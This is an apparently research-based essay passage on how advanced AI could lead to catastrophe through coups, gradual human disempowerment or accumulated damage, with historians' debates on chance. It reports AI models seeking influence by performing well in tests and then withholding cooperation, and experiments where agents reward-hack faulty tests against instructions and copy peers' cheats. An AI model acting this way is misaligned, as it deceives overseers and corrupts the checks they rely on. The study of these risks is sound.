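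Outsiders could spot the warning signs of an AI workforce loyal to a leader in procurement contracts and in the systems' instructions, if they had the right to read them. But this loyalty looks like ordinary obedience until the leader gives an illegal order. Secret loyalties would be harder to find, for the same reason that hidden goals are. However, someone has to put them there, and that person probably needs help from colleagues who might reveal the plan.

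Even with AI, people could still refuse to help with some coups, but they would have to refuse earlier. The decision would shift from the soldier who is given an order during the coup to the engineer or procurement official who is asked, perhaps years before, to build or buy a system that will obey one person. Their refusals could matter just as much as a soldier's, but they may not realize that the system could be used in a coup, and a leader can look for another engineer if one refuses.

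## Gradual loss of human influence

People could lose control of their societies without a coup or a takeover by AI. In the account that Kulveit and colleagues give, companies, officials and consumers only have to go on making choices that suit them at the time. The argument makes six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly produce results that people want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
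2. People steer these systems partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, and partly because the systems can't run without human work.
3. As AI takes over that work, both kinds of control weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that harm people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, since money can buy political influence and politics shapes markets.
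6. If all the systems drift together, people end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

Most of the argument depends on the distinction between explicit and implicit control. *Explicit* control is what people do on purpose, as when they vote, strike or boycott a company. *Implicit* control is the influence they have because others need them. A king who lets his farmers starve soon runs out of food, even if no farmer protests. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook implicit control because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

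### The economy, culture and the state

In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of gross domestic product (GDP). About 60% of GDP goes to labour, a share that has stayed fairly stable for over a century. The two figures overlap because workers spend much of what they earn. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply coffee in exchange for wages, and most of their customers buy it with wages of their own. If AI does the work instead, wages stop funding these purchases, and what people want has less effect on what the economy produces.

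Employers have reasons to replace workers with AI besides keeping up with competitors. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert takes years to train. Employing people also involves payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules that don't apply to software. Expectations about AI add to the pressure to switch. A student who thinks AI will soon do most legal research may not study law, and a law firm that agrees may stop hiring trainees, leaving fewer people able to do the job a few years later.

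Wages might not give much warning. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages grow during the early years of automation and then collapse before AI can do every task.

"Gradual Disempowerment" distinguishes two degrees of loss. In *relative disempowerment*, people stay rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. If the economy grows tenfold while people's share of spending falls from all of it to a fifth, they are twice as rich as before but decide only a fifth of what the economy makes. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy as a whole is rich. This could happen because the supply of land doesn't grow with the economy. If AI-run businesses control four-fifths of spending and want land for data centres and power stations, they can outbid people who want it for food and housing.

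Kulveit and colleagues apply evolutionary theory to culture. Beliefs and customs have always needed living people to pass them on, which limits how harmful they can become. A cult that tells its members to stop eating dies out with them, though less harmful ideologies can last a long time. If AI systems also write, recommend and repeat ideas, an ideology could spread even if its human followers do badly.

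An early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot showed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it and journalists wrote about them, so text about Sydney became training data for later models. Models from other companies would then adopt a similar persona after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but the persona seems to have lasted partly because models reproduce it easily.

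States need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Soldiers and officials can stop a coup by refusing orders, and the risk of refusal also restrains ordinary governments, which have to avoid orders that too many of their staff would ignore. Kulveit and colleagues compare an automated state to *rentier states*, which live largely on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens' taxes and consent. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI systems to draft, explain and carry out laws.

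If wages disappear, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on the state for their living just as the state stopped depending on them. In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches* (2025), Kulveit compares such answers to a shell game because they move the problem from one system to another. People say that the state will fix the economy, that democratic culture will hold the state accountable, and that rules or markets will protect the culture. Each answer is reasonable alone, but relies on a system that is also coming to need people less.

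### Two earlier accounts

Paul Christiano described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). Its first part is about measurement. A police force can lower the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it. A system that learns by trial and error to reduce the number will use whatever works. At first people notice when this goes wrong and choose better measures, but eventually the systems become too complex for them to correct. Investors still own shares, for example, but their advisers mislead them into thinking they influence the companies.

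The second part of Christiano's account is about AI systems that seek influence. If training happens to produce such a system, it will do well in tests, because doing well is how it gains influence. These systems make themselves useful until society could not recover from many of them failing at once, and then they stop cooperating. The end might be violent, or it might be as quiet as a general giving an order and nothing happening.

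Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on this second part. In their account, people can lose influence even if AI systems follow instructions and don't seek power, because of what companies and states use the systems for.

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) is more directly about whether anyone's choices matter. In his main story, companies buy software that manages staff better than human managers do. The companies that automate most make deals faster and come to trade mainly with one another. Mining, construction and manufacturing companies eventually form a "production web" that can run without people. The web supplies cheap goods for years, which makes it hard to argue in court that it harms anyone. In the end it uses up resources that people need but machines don't, such as drinking water and farmland.

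Critch then changes the details, so that engineers lose their jobs before managers, or banks automate instead of being left behind, but the ending stays the same. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, no matter who is walking in front.

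In Critch's production web, competition keeps the group together. Countries with strict rules either loosen them or fall behind countries with lax ones. He also describes a fast version, in which automated trading organisations do much the same within about two years. This version is almost as quick as a takeover, but it still doesn't depend on any particular person's decision.

But groups can influence a process that individuals acting alone cannot. Critch points out that it may be easier to persuade a whole group to skip a restaurant than to persuade one member to leave the group. He also notes that some such processes are good for people.

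### How steady pressure produces a sudden change

Critch gives no growth rates, but a calculation can illustrate how this kind of selection works. Suppose AI-run firms produce 10% of an economy's output and grow 20 percentage points a year faster than human-run firms, compounding continuously. The ratio of AI-run to human-run output then grows by a factor of e^0.2, or about 1.22, every year. For AI-run firms to reach 90% of output, this ratio has to rise 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9, which takes ln(81) ÷ 0.2, or about 22 years.

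| Years from the 10% mark | AI-run share of output | Percentage points gained per year at that time |
|---|---|---|
| −12 | 1% | 0.2 |
| 0 | 10% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 23% | 3.6 |
| 11 | 50% | 5.0 |
| 17 | 77% | 3.6 |
| 22 | 90% | 1.8 |

AI-run firms have the same advantage every year, but their share grows 25 times as fast at 50% as it does at 1%. They take 12 years to get from 1% to 10%, and in the next 12 they pass 50%. Someone living through the middle years might look for the event that set off the change, but there wouldn't be one. The timing depends heavily on the size of the advantage. If it were 5 points instead of 20, going from 10% to 90% would take 88 years.

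A tax that halved the 20-point gap would double the time to 44 years without changing the result. To stop the shift, a tax would have to remove the whole gap, keep removing it as AI improved, and apply almost everywhere. Suppose AI-run firms start with 10% of output in every country, and governments cancel their advantage in countries that produce 80% of the world's output. The AI-run firms outside the rule then have 2% of world output. If they keep growing 20 points faster than everyone else, they reach half of world output in about 19 years, compared with 11 if there were no rule.

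Governments could do better by refusing to trade with firms outside the rule, which would make it harder for those firms to keep growing. They would also have to check more than job titles, since a company could keep a human director who approves whatever its AI recommends. Kulveit and colleagues likewise warn that if only some countries hold back, the most powerful economies may be the ones where people have least influence.

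The calculation shows only who runs the firms. Critics of the argument begin by pointing out that a firm with no human managers can still have human owners.

### Owners, advisers and voters

The most detailed criticism is *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) by Tom Davidson, who also worked on the study of AI-enabled coups. He accepts that human wages may disappear, but argues that if AI systems earn no wages either, all income goes to the people who own capital, and they can have AI invest it for them. Even if AI systems were paid, competition among cheap copies would hold their pay down, and governments could tax it. Davidson concludes that a few people would become extremely rich while the rest lost their economic power, rather than everyone losing it.

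Kulveit replied that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, though the King has little say in how the government spends it. Kulveit and colleagues also cite the English landed aristocracy, who began the Industrial Revolution with most of the wealth and connections but lost power to new entrepreneurs. Owners today could likewise hold the wrong assets, although good AI advice should help them avoid that mistake.

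The monarchy is a weaker example of gradual loss than it looks. The Crown's decline took centuries, but it included fights that people noticed at the time, and some of them could have gone the other way. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I in 1649, and his son James II lost the throne in 1688 after another struggle with Parliament. Later kings gave way partly because they knew what had happened to earlier ones.

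Davidson's other main point is that, if alignment works, the people who make the key decisions about AI can ask a truthful AI system whether they are about to lose power, and it will tell them. Only a few states and companies lead in AI, so there may be just a few dozen of these people, and they deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier to sustain. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses influence despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Critch is far more pessimistic. In a 2024 passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, he put the chance that humanity gradually cedes control to AI and dies out as a result at 50%.

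Kulveit responds in *Shell Games and Flinches* by asking whom the AI is aligned to. Companies and governments build the most capable systems, so a minister's AI adviser may put the ministry's interests before the minister's own. By the time such advisers exist, weaker AI will already have changed how these institutions work and what they reward. People also need time to consider advice, and an organisation that waits days for them to decide may lose to one that lets its AI decide in seconds.

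Governments can fail to coordinate even when their AI advisers give good advice. Suppose half the governments in a race let their advisers negotiate limits on automation and the other half refuse. The race continues, and the governments that wanted limits have to keep up. Even if every government wants a deal, they may disagree about how to share the burden.

Davidson also tried to build the strongest version of the argument he was criticising. In it, about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete. Truthful AI is available, but most people prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant risks. These people adopt beliefs that justify what they are already doing, such as the view that it's fine for AI to spend resources on its own projects. The few who want honest advice get it, but they hold a shrinking share of the economy. Davidson found this version more convincing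 than he had expected.

The right to vote might protect people who own nothing. Pensioners do no paid work, yet in many democracies they are among the groups politicians most fear offending. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil in 1969, and oil revenue has not made its government ignore voters. Both cases suggest that established institutions can outlast the economic conditions that helped create them. But neither shows what would happen if hardly anyone were economically useful, which no known democracy has experienced. Norway still taxes its workers, and pensioners live in countries that depend on other people's labour.

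Davidson's criticism weakens the claim that *everyone* would lose influence. But most people would be no better off in his alternative, where they lose their influence to a small group of owners and officials. If that group kept power permanently, the result would fit Ord's description of a world in chains. The two outcomes also overlap, since Kulveit thinks gradual disempowerment makes coups more likely.

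### Conflict, backlash and differences between countries

Jedlička thinks gradual accounts are too smooth. He complains that they contain only self-reinforcing feedback and lists what they leave out, starting with how people interpret events. If customers believe that a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, the public may blame AI for layoffs that had other causes, and the political effect will be the same as if AI had caused them.

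People who feel threatened also organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811–12, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Jedlička notes that many of the people AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the textile workers were. He imagines two political blocs forming: "AI-loyalists", whose jobs or companions depend on AI, and radicals who have lost work or independence because of it.

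He also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union regulates markets and protects workers more than the United States does, and China's Communist Party tightly controls companies and public debate. The three may adopt AI at different speeds and for different purposes.

From this, Jedlička develops the idea of a *social singularity*. A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI begins to improve explosively. A social singularity is a break in society that happens because people expect the technological one and that is large enough to change how AI develops. It could come first and even prevent the event people feared. It would also add to the gradual story a period of open conflict whose result depends on what particular leaders and movements do.

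Two of the earlier accounts do include conflict, and give reasons why the opposition might lose. Christiano expects populist demands for reform, but thinks they will be poorly aimed. He also expects some states to slow down and fall behind. In one of Critch's versions, people ask their governments to shut down the production web, but the governments find that they could do so only through civil war. Kulveit and colleagues say less about opposition, mainly that automated surveillance and policing could make protest ineffective.

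History supports Jedlička's prediction that people will resist, but it gives less support to the hope that they will win. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect. Differences between countries don't guarantee protection either, because a rule that covers only part of the world may just delay the change. These differences would protect people better if cautious countries could stay competitive, or if their citizens could see what was going wrong elsewhere in time to avoid it. Jedlička thinks the gradual scenario might unfold for years much as described, until unrest interrupts it.

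### Early evidence

If AI is starting to replace people, young workers seem to be the first affected. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, found a 13% relative decline in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI. Employment among more experienced workers in the same jobs held steady or grew.

If firms had stopped training people for work they think AI will do, junior hiring would probably drop without mass layoffs. A slump in the industries that offer these jobs would look similar, since firms often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. The absence of widespread job losses is only weak evidence against the gradual account, in which wages can rise for years before they fall. In the selection example, AI-run firms that produce 1% of output increase their share by only a fifth of a percentage point a year, which could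 easily go unnoticed in national statistics. The account is therefore hard to refute at this stage, and its supporters should not count every year without visible disruption as evidence for it.

Language models used as evaluators tend to favour their own output. If companies use them to judge job applications, articles or research proposals, people could lose out to AI even where they do better work.

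Evidence about individual users comes from *Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Mrinank Sharma, Miles McCain, and two co-authors of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud. The four analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for exchanges that might lead users to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their own values. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand was a severe case, but severe cases were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. Some users, for example, seemed to send personal messages exactly as Claude had written them.

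The study measured the potential for harm in single conversations, so it can't show whether people are losing influence over companies or governments. Even so, two of its results fit the version of the argument that Davidson found hardest to dismiss. The share of conversations with this potential grew over time, and users gave those conversations higher ratings. A company that trains its models to please users could therefore unintentionally make the problem worse, and its customers would be unlikely to complain.

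## Accumulated damage and a triggering event

The accumulative path that Kasirzadeh describes ends in societal collapse, unlike gradual disempowerment. AI systems do harm by failing, misleading people or being used by criminals, and the damage builds up until some shock triggers the collapse.

Gradual disempowerment and accumulating damage could happen together, but they would look different while under way. Gradual disempowerment might cause very few accidents. If damage were accumulating, incidents should become more frequent, and people should take longer to recover from them.

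### How small failures combine

Kasirzadeh draws on systems analysis, the study of how connected parts produce behaviour that none of them would produce alone. She describes a disaster in four stages. First, a small disturbance occurs, such as a bug in one AI model. Second, it spreads to whatever depends on that model. Third, it grows. This can happen when one system's error becomes another system's input and is magnified at each step, or when a disturbance feeds back on itself. For example, a government watches its citizens more closely, they resist, and it responds with more surveillance. Fourth, the system crosses a threshold and changes abruptly, like glass that shatters under slowly increasing pressure.

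Chin cites Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that minor failures in complex, tightly connected systems can cause accidents by interacting in ways nobody foresaw, even when each part seems to work as intended.

Kasirzadeh draws the decisive and accumulative paths as two networks. The decisive path starts from a single source, a superintelligent system with a harmful goal. The system is connected to almost everything, so its effects reach every part of society. Each gain in computing power or resources helps it gain more, and nothing limits this growth the way scarce prey limits the number of predators. The accumulative path starts from several clusters of ordinary AI systems, each of which affects only some parts of society. These effects combine and reinforce one another, society becomes worse at correcting itself, and finally a trigger causes it to collapse.

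Removing the source from the first network prevents the catastrophe. In the second network, the other clusters remain after one is removed, but society might then be strong enough to survive the trigger.

### The "perfect storm" of 2040

Kasirzadeh calls her scenario "the perfect storm MISTER", after the threats it combines: manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible by 2040. Criminals hack household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids, while small laboratories use AI to make deadlier pathogens. Governments watch everyone, so people censor themselves.

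Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A universal basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes needed to fund it, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The world economy has split into an American-led bloc and a Chinese-centred one.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Already unstable markets crash, and people riot. Years of disinformation have left them unwilling to trust anyone who tries to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks also begin to fail. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help one another, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

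The scenario illustrates every stage, but its trigger is too large to be a good test of the hypothesis. Blackouts across three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society. To show that the earlier damage mattered, one would have to argue that the world of 2025 would have recovered from the same attack. That seems plausible, since governments that trusted each other could share equipment and engineers, but the scenario doesn't establish it.

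### The simplest tipping point

A one-line equation shows how slow change can produce a sudden event:

dx/dt = r + x − x³

Here *x* measures how disrupted society is. Society works normally when *x* is near −1 and has collapsed when *x* is near 1. The accumulated stress is *r*, and dx/dt is the rate at which *x* changes. When *r* is 0, *x* can settle at either −1 or 1, and the boundary between them is at 0. If a shock raises *x* from −1 but leaves it below 0, *x* falls back to −1.

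Suppose society starts at *x* = −1 and *r* rises slowly. As *r* approaches 0.385, *x* rises only to about −0.58. At that threshold the normal state disappears and *x* jumps to about 1.15, a change four times as large as its entire earlier rise. If *r* had risen in steps of 0.001, the 385th step would have caused the collapse, though it was no bigger than the others.

In practice a shock would probably cause the collapse before *r* got that far. For different levels of stress, the table gives the smallest sudden push that would tip the system and the time a small disturbance takes to shrink by half (in arbitrary units).

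| Stress *r* | Normal state *x* | Smallest push that causes collapse | Time for a small disturbance to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| 0.3 | −0.79 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 0.11 | 3.7 |

A push of 0.2 does no lasting harm when *r* is 0.3, but it causes collapse when *r* is 0.38. Investigators would easily find the push and might blame whoever caused it. But if pushes of that size come about once a year, preventing this one would only have delayed the collapse by a year or so. Reducing *r* from 0.38 to 0.3 would have protected society against every push smaller than 0.45. The collapse in this example is therefore mostly structural, although its date is highly contingent.

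*Expecting the Unexpected* (Dakos, 2011) describes a similar case in the coral reefs of the Caribbean. Overfishing and nutrient pollution put the reefs under growing stress during the 1960s and 1970s. The corals seemed to recover from a hurricane in 1981, as they had from many earlier ones. A couple of years later, a disease killed almost all the sea urchins, which had kept algae under control by eating them. Algae took over and the corals crashed. The disease was the trigger, but the crash is hard to explain without the two decades of stress before it.

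The model also shows why such a collapse is hard to reverse. Reducing *r* to 0 afterwards leaves society collapsed, with its state still near 1. Society returns to normal only if *r* falls below about −0.385, so conditions must become much better than they were before the trouble started.

Nobody has shown that this equation describes a society, or that a society has a threshold of this kind. Stress doesn't have to keep rising, and the public backlash that Jedlička expects might lower or raise it. A large enough shock can bring down a healthy system, so a sudden collapse doesn't prove that there was a slow build-up.

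### Failures that spread between AI agents

Experiments now provide evidence for one stage of the account, the spread of failures from one AI system to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents to study reward hacking, which means getting a passing grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade agents to write code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

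Agents working alone cheated in 7% of cases. Others worked in teams and could read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions. When the file contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% when the file contained only honest work. Catching cheats gave limited protection in another experiment, where an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

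Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. Every network contained one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. On one problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents said nothing. Warnings from the honest agents kept it to 12%. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest did so 2% of the time.

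In a separate experiment, warnings worked much less well when the record marked a cheat as accepted. After a warning, 82% of agents cheated, compared with 20% when the record did not label the cheat.

The cheating did not always spread. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed the rule. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. About 80% of the agents in the study were copies of one model, gpt-5.6-luna, so a more varied population might behave quite differently. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real incident in which bad behaviour seems to have spread through a swarm of agents, though the agents may already have been inclined to cheat.

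We can infer little about whole societies from these results. The cheating did not make the networks more fragile or damage anything that people relied on, and no network collapsed. Societies also have courts, journalists and engineers who can switch a faulty system off. The experiments do make it more believable that many AI systems could go wrong together, especially if thousands of companies use copies of the same model and let those copies read each other's work.

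### Could people rebuild?

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that the breakdown in her scenario would not be an existential catastrophe, because civilisations have collapsed before and humanity recovered. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any past civilisation. In the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, an outbreak in one region disrupted economies and supply chains around the world.

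This explains how a collapse could become global. Recovery would then be harder, because there might be no neighbours who escaped the collapse to trade with and learn from, as there are after a local one. But this doesn't show that recovery would be impossible, and most economies recovered from the pandemic.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. Evidence for one of these failures does not support the others. People live in many places and circumstances, and some could probably adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. Similarly, anyone who predicts irreversible collapse has to explain why the survivors could never restore a viable civilisation.

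In the tipping-point model, collapse is permanent only if the survivors cannot bring *r* below −0.385. Whether they can depends on what they have left, such as technical knowledge, fuel and working institutions. Kasirzadeh says little about this. She does allow for a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the accumulated damage is catastrophic but not existential, and the case for that version is considerably better.

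### Would anyone see it coming?

The second objection is that the accumulative account is too complicated to predict anything. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is an advantage because taking it seriously would lead people to build better monitoring. She adds that computer simulations could test the hypothesis, but leaves open which early-warning signals would show that a threshold was close.

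Ecologists and climate scientists have studied this problem for years. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009) explain that many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. This *critical slowing down* appears in the last column of the table above. A disturbance takes about ten times as long to halve at *r* = 0.38 as at *r* = 0, although the normal state has moved only from −1 to −0.63.

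Slower recovery produces two other signals. Each measurement becomes more like the one before (rising autocorrelation), and the measurements vary more because the effects of successive shocks pile up. If small random shocks hit the model once per unit of time, the correlation between successive measurements rises from 0.14 at *r* = 0 to 0.83 at *r* = 0.38, and the variance roughly triples. Scheffer and colleagues cite a study of eight abrupt changes in the ancient climate, which found that autocorrelation rose before all of them.

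Financial crises are a harder test, and closer to what Kasirzadeh has in mind. *Critical slowing down as an early warning signal for financial crises?* (Diks, Hommes and Wang, 2018) looked for these signals before four crashes. It measured the trend in autocorrelation on a scale from −1 (a steady fall) to 1 (a steady rise). In the American share index, autocorrelation tended to rise before Black Monday in 1987 (0.78), as the theory predicts. In the main share indices used for the later crises, it tended to fall before the Asian crisis of 1997 (−0.29), the dot-com crash of 2000 (−0.67) and the crisis of 2008 (−0.64). Autocorrelation did rise before 2008 in a measure of credit risk, but someone watching at the time would have had to know which series to trust.

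False alarms are also common. In simulations described in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), a test based on variance that caught 90% of approaching transitions had a false-alarm rate of 49%. If 5 out of 100 systems were approaching a threshold, this test would raise 4 or 5 correct alarms and about 47 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in ten would be correct. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) points out that systems that collapse by chance can show the same statistical patterns, so checking the method only against known collapses can hide the problem.

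A lack of warning signals is not reassuring either. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in a system with many variables, the stable ones can mask the signal from the one about to fail. A honey bee colony is much easier to measure than a society, yet *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports the negative result stated in its title.

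For society as a whole, nobody knows which variable to measure. There is only one global civilisation, so researchers can't find its threshold by watching others collapse. The statistics also need long records, while AI may change conditions within a few years.

It seems more promising to test particular systems directly. Scheffer and colleagues note that how quickly a system recovers from a small, deliberate disturbance can indicate how close it is to a threshold. A hospital could switch off its AI scheduling system for a day and measure how long its staff take to clear the backlog. If recovery takes twice as long every year, the hospital may be nearing a threshold, though the test doesn't predict when it would collapse.

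### If AI stops improving

The distinction between decisive and accumulative risk also affects arguments about how humanity might survive. The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne describe four "survival stories", any one of which is enough for humanity to survive in their model. AI might never become powerful enough to destroy humanity (a technical plateau), people might ban dangerous AI research (a cultural plateau), powerful AI might have goals compatible with human survival, or people might reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

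Kate Vredenburgh objects in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* that a technical plateau would not remove accumulative risk. Companies and governments could keep connecting existing AI systems to banks, courts and armies long after the technology stopped improving, so *r* in the tipping-point model could continue to rise.

Vredenburgh also doubts that accidents would warn people in time. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne think a ban is more likely to follow a serious accident than careful reflection. But a system that is losing its resilience may absorb shocks well until it is close to the threshold. Her example is banking, where decades of deregulation led banks to hold less cash. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so its difficulties did not lead to stricter rules. Since the 2008 crisis, central banks have relied more on stress tests, which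 estimate how banks would cope with a sudden shock. Vredenburgh wants similar tests for society's vulnerability to AI.

The precautionary principle is roughly the rule that one should avoid policies with a suitable likelihood of very serious harm. Vredenburgh points out that whether it justifies acting sooner depends on if regulators judge each use of AI separately or all of them together. Suppose 1,000 deployments each carry an independent 0.01% chance of starting a disaster. A regulator who looked at only one would reasonably approve it, but the chance that at least one of the thousand starts a disaster is about 9.5%. The principle does not specify which approach regulators should take, and she thinks politicians' record on climate change gives little reason to expect them to consider the combined risk. The same problem arises for decisive risk if developers reach a dangerous system through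 many small improvements, each of which looks safe enough to approve.

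## How historians argue about chance and structure

In the tipping-point model, an ordinary push can bring down a society that earlier stress has weakened. Montesquieu made a similar argument about Rome in 1734. He wrote that if the chance result of one battle ruined a state, a general cause had made the state's survival depend on a single battle. Historians still disagree about how much of such a collapse to attribute to the battle and how much to the general cause, and people who tell stories about AI catastrophe usually assume an answer without arguing for it.

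### Carr and Cleopatra's nose

In his 1961 lectures *What Is History?*, the British historian E. H. Carr attacked the idea that history is a series of accidents. The traditional example of such an accident is the shape of Cleopatra's nose. Antony lost the Battle of Actium because he was infatuated with her, so a different nose might have changed the history of Rome. A more recent example is the death of King Alexander of Greece in 1920, after his pet monkey bit him. Winston Churchill remarked that a quarter of a million people died of that bite, because of the events that followed.

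Carr accepted that such accidents change the course of history. He rejected Marx's suggestion that they only speed it up or slow it down, and saw no reason to think that some other accident had made up for Lenin's early death. He also thought that accidents have causes. Following the historian J. B. Bury, he described an accident as a collision between two independent causal chains.

Carr complained that we learn nothing from chance events. In his example, Jones drives home from a party after drinking too much, in a car with bad brakes, and at a blind corner he kills Robinson, who is crossing the road to buy cigarettes. Robinson would have lived if he hadn't smoked. But officials can reduce road deaths by dealing with drunk drivers, bad brakes and blind corners, not by stopping people from smoking. Carr called the first three causes rational and the smoking accidental.

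This tests whether a cause is useful to know about, but it doesn't settle how easily things could have gone differently. According to *History and Causality. Notorious E. H. Carr*, the philosopher Michael Oakeshott objected that Carr was committed to ordering the past in advance. For someone trying to prevent a catastrophe, though, usefulness is a sensible test, and more accidents pass it than Carr's examples suggest. Nobody can plan for monkey bites, but false alarms in missile-warning systems recur, and engineers can make them rarer.

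Carr also called speculation about what might have happened a parlour game. He thought people speculated this way about the Russian Revolution because they remembered when all the options were open and disliked the outcome. With AI, many of the options are still open, so asking what would happen if someone chose differently is part of deciding what to do.

### Braudel's slow structures and Sewell's Bastille

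Fernand Braudel, the leading historian of the French Annales school, gave events an even smaller role. In *Histoire et sciences sociales* (1958) and his book on the Mediterranean, he distinguished three time scales. Political events take days or years, and cycles in the economy and population take decades. Beneath both is the *longue durée*, the history of geography, climate and habits of mind, which can last for centuries. In *Logics of History*, the American historian William Sewell (2016) writes that Braudel saw events as froth on the waves.

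Carr thought that theories of chance appeal to nations in decline, much as weak students like to say that exams are a lottery. Braudel drafted much of his book on the Mediterranean as a prisoner of war in Germany, and later recalled that he had needed to believe that history was written at a deeper level than the daily news. His experience suggests that a belief in structure can be consoling too, but the comfort people take in either view is not evidence that it is right or wrong.

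Even the slowest structures can change quickly. The think tank R Street cites the Black Death, which killed 30% to 50% of England's population. The Statute of Labourers of 1351 was meant to freeze wages and made changing jobs punishable by prison, but officials could not enforce it. Wages rose, people moved, and serfdom broke down. The plague was short on Braudel's timescale, yet it helped end an arrangement that had lasted for centuries.

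Sewell wants to give events a larger role without giving up structures. He defines a historical event as a chain of occurrences that people notice at the time and that lastingly transforms structures. It begins with a break in routine. Most breaks lead nowhere because people punish them, ignore them or explain them away. A bar fight, for example, usually ends when the bouncer throws someone out. But if one fighter is black and the other white, the fight may become a racial brawl, draw in violent police, set off a riot across the city and ruin the mayor. The fight can spread beyond the bar because the bar's routines are connected to race relations and politics.

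His main case is the fall of the Bastille. By July 1789 the near-bankruptcy of the French state had become a dispute about who had the right to rule. On 11 July Louis XVI dismissed his liberal minister Necker and began to surround Paris with troops. Three days later Parisians seized at least thirty thousand muskets from the Invalides, a military complex, and then went to the Bastille for gunpowder, because they had almost none. Nearly a hundred of them died taking the fortress, which held the powder and seven prisoners.

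The attack would save the deputies of the National Assembly, but at first they thought it was a disaster and feared it would strengthen the king. They began to praise it on 16 July, after the king had ordered the troops away. On 20 July, when one deputy proposed condemning political violence, others defended the attack as a legitimate act of the people. In Sewell's view, those days of argument produced the modern idea of revolution, in which a people rightfully overthrows its rulers by force.

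So even those with the most at stake may misread a decisive moment while it is happening. Bankruptcy had made some upheaval likely, but it had not determined what people would believe afterwards. Sewell's definition is limited, however, because it identifies events by their results. We can't use it to determine how often a break of a given size changes anything, or whether a riot in August would have had the same effect.

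### What "contingent" means

In *Historical Contingency* (1997), the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem defined contingency as sensitivity to conditions. An outcome is contingent to the extent that small changes in what came before would have led to a different one, and necessary to the extent that many different starting points lead to the same one. This differs from the common use of "contingent", which often means uncaused or unpredictable. A marble dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, while a marble balanced on a ridge may roll into either valley, but both movements have causes and follow the same laws.

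How much chance mattered depends on how specifically one describes the outcome. The outbreak of a war over Serbia in August 1914 probably depended on many small events, but the outbreak of some war between great powers before 1930 may have depended on far fewer.

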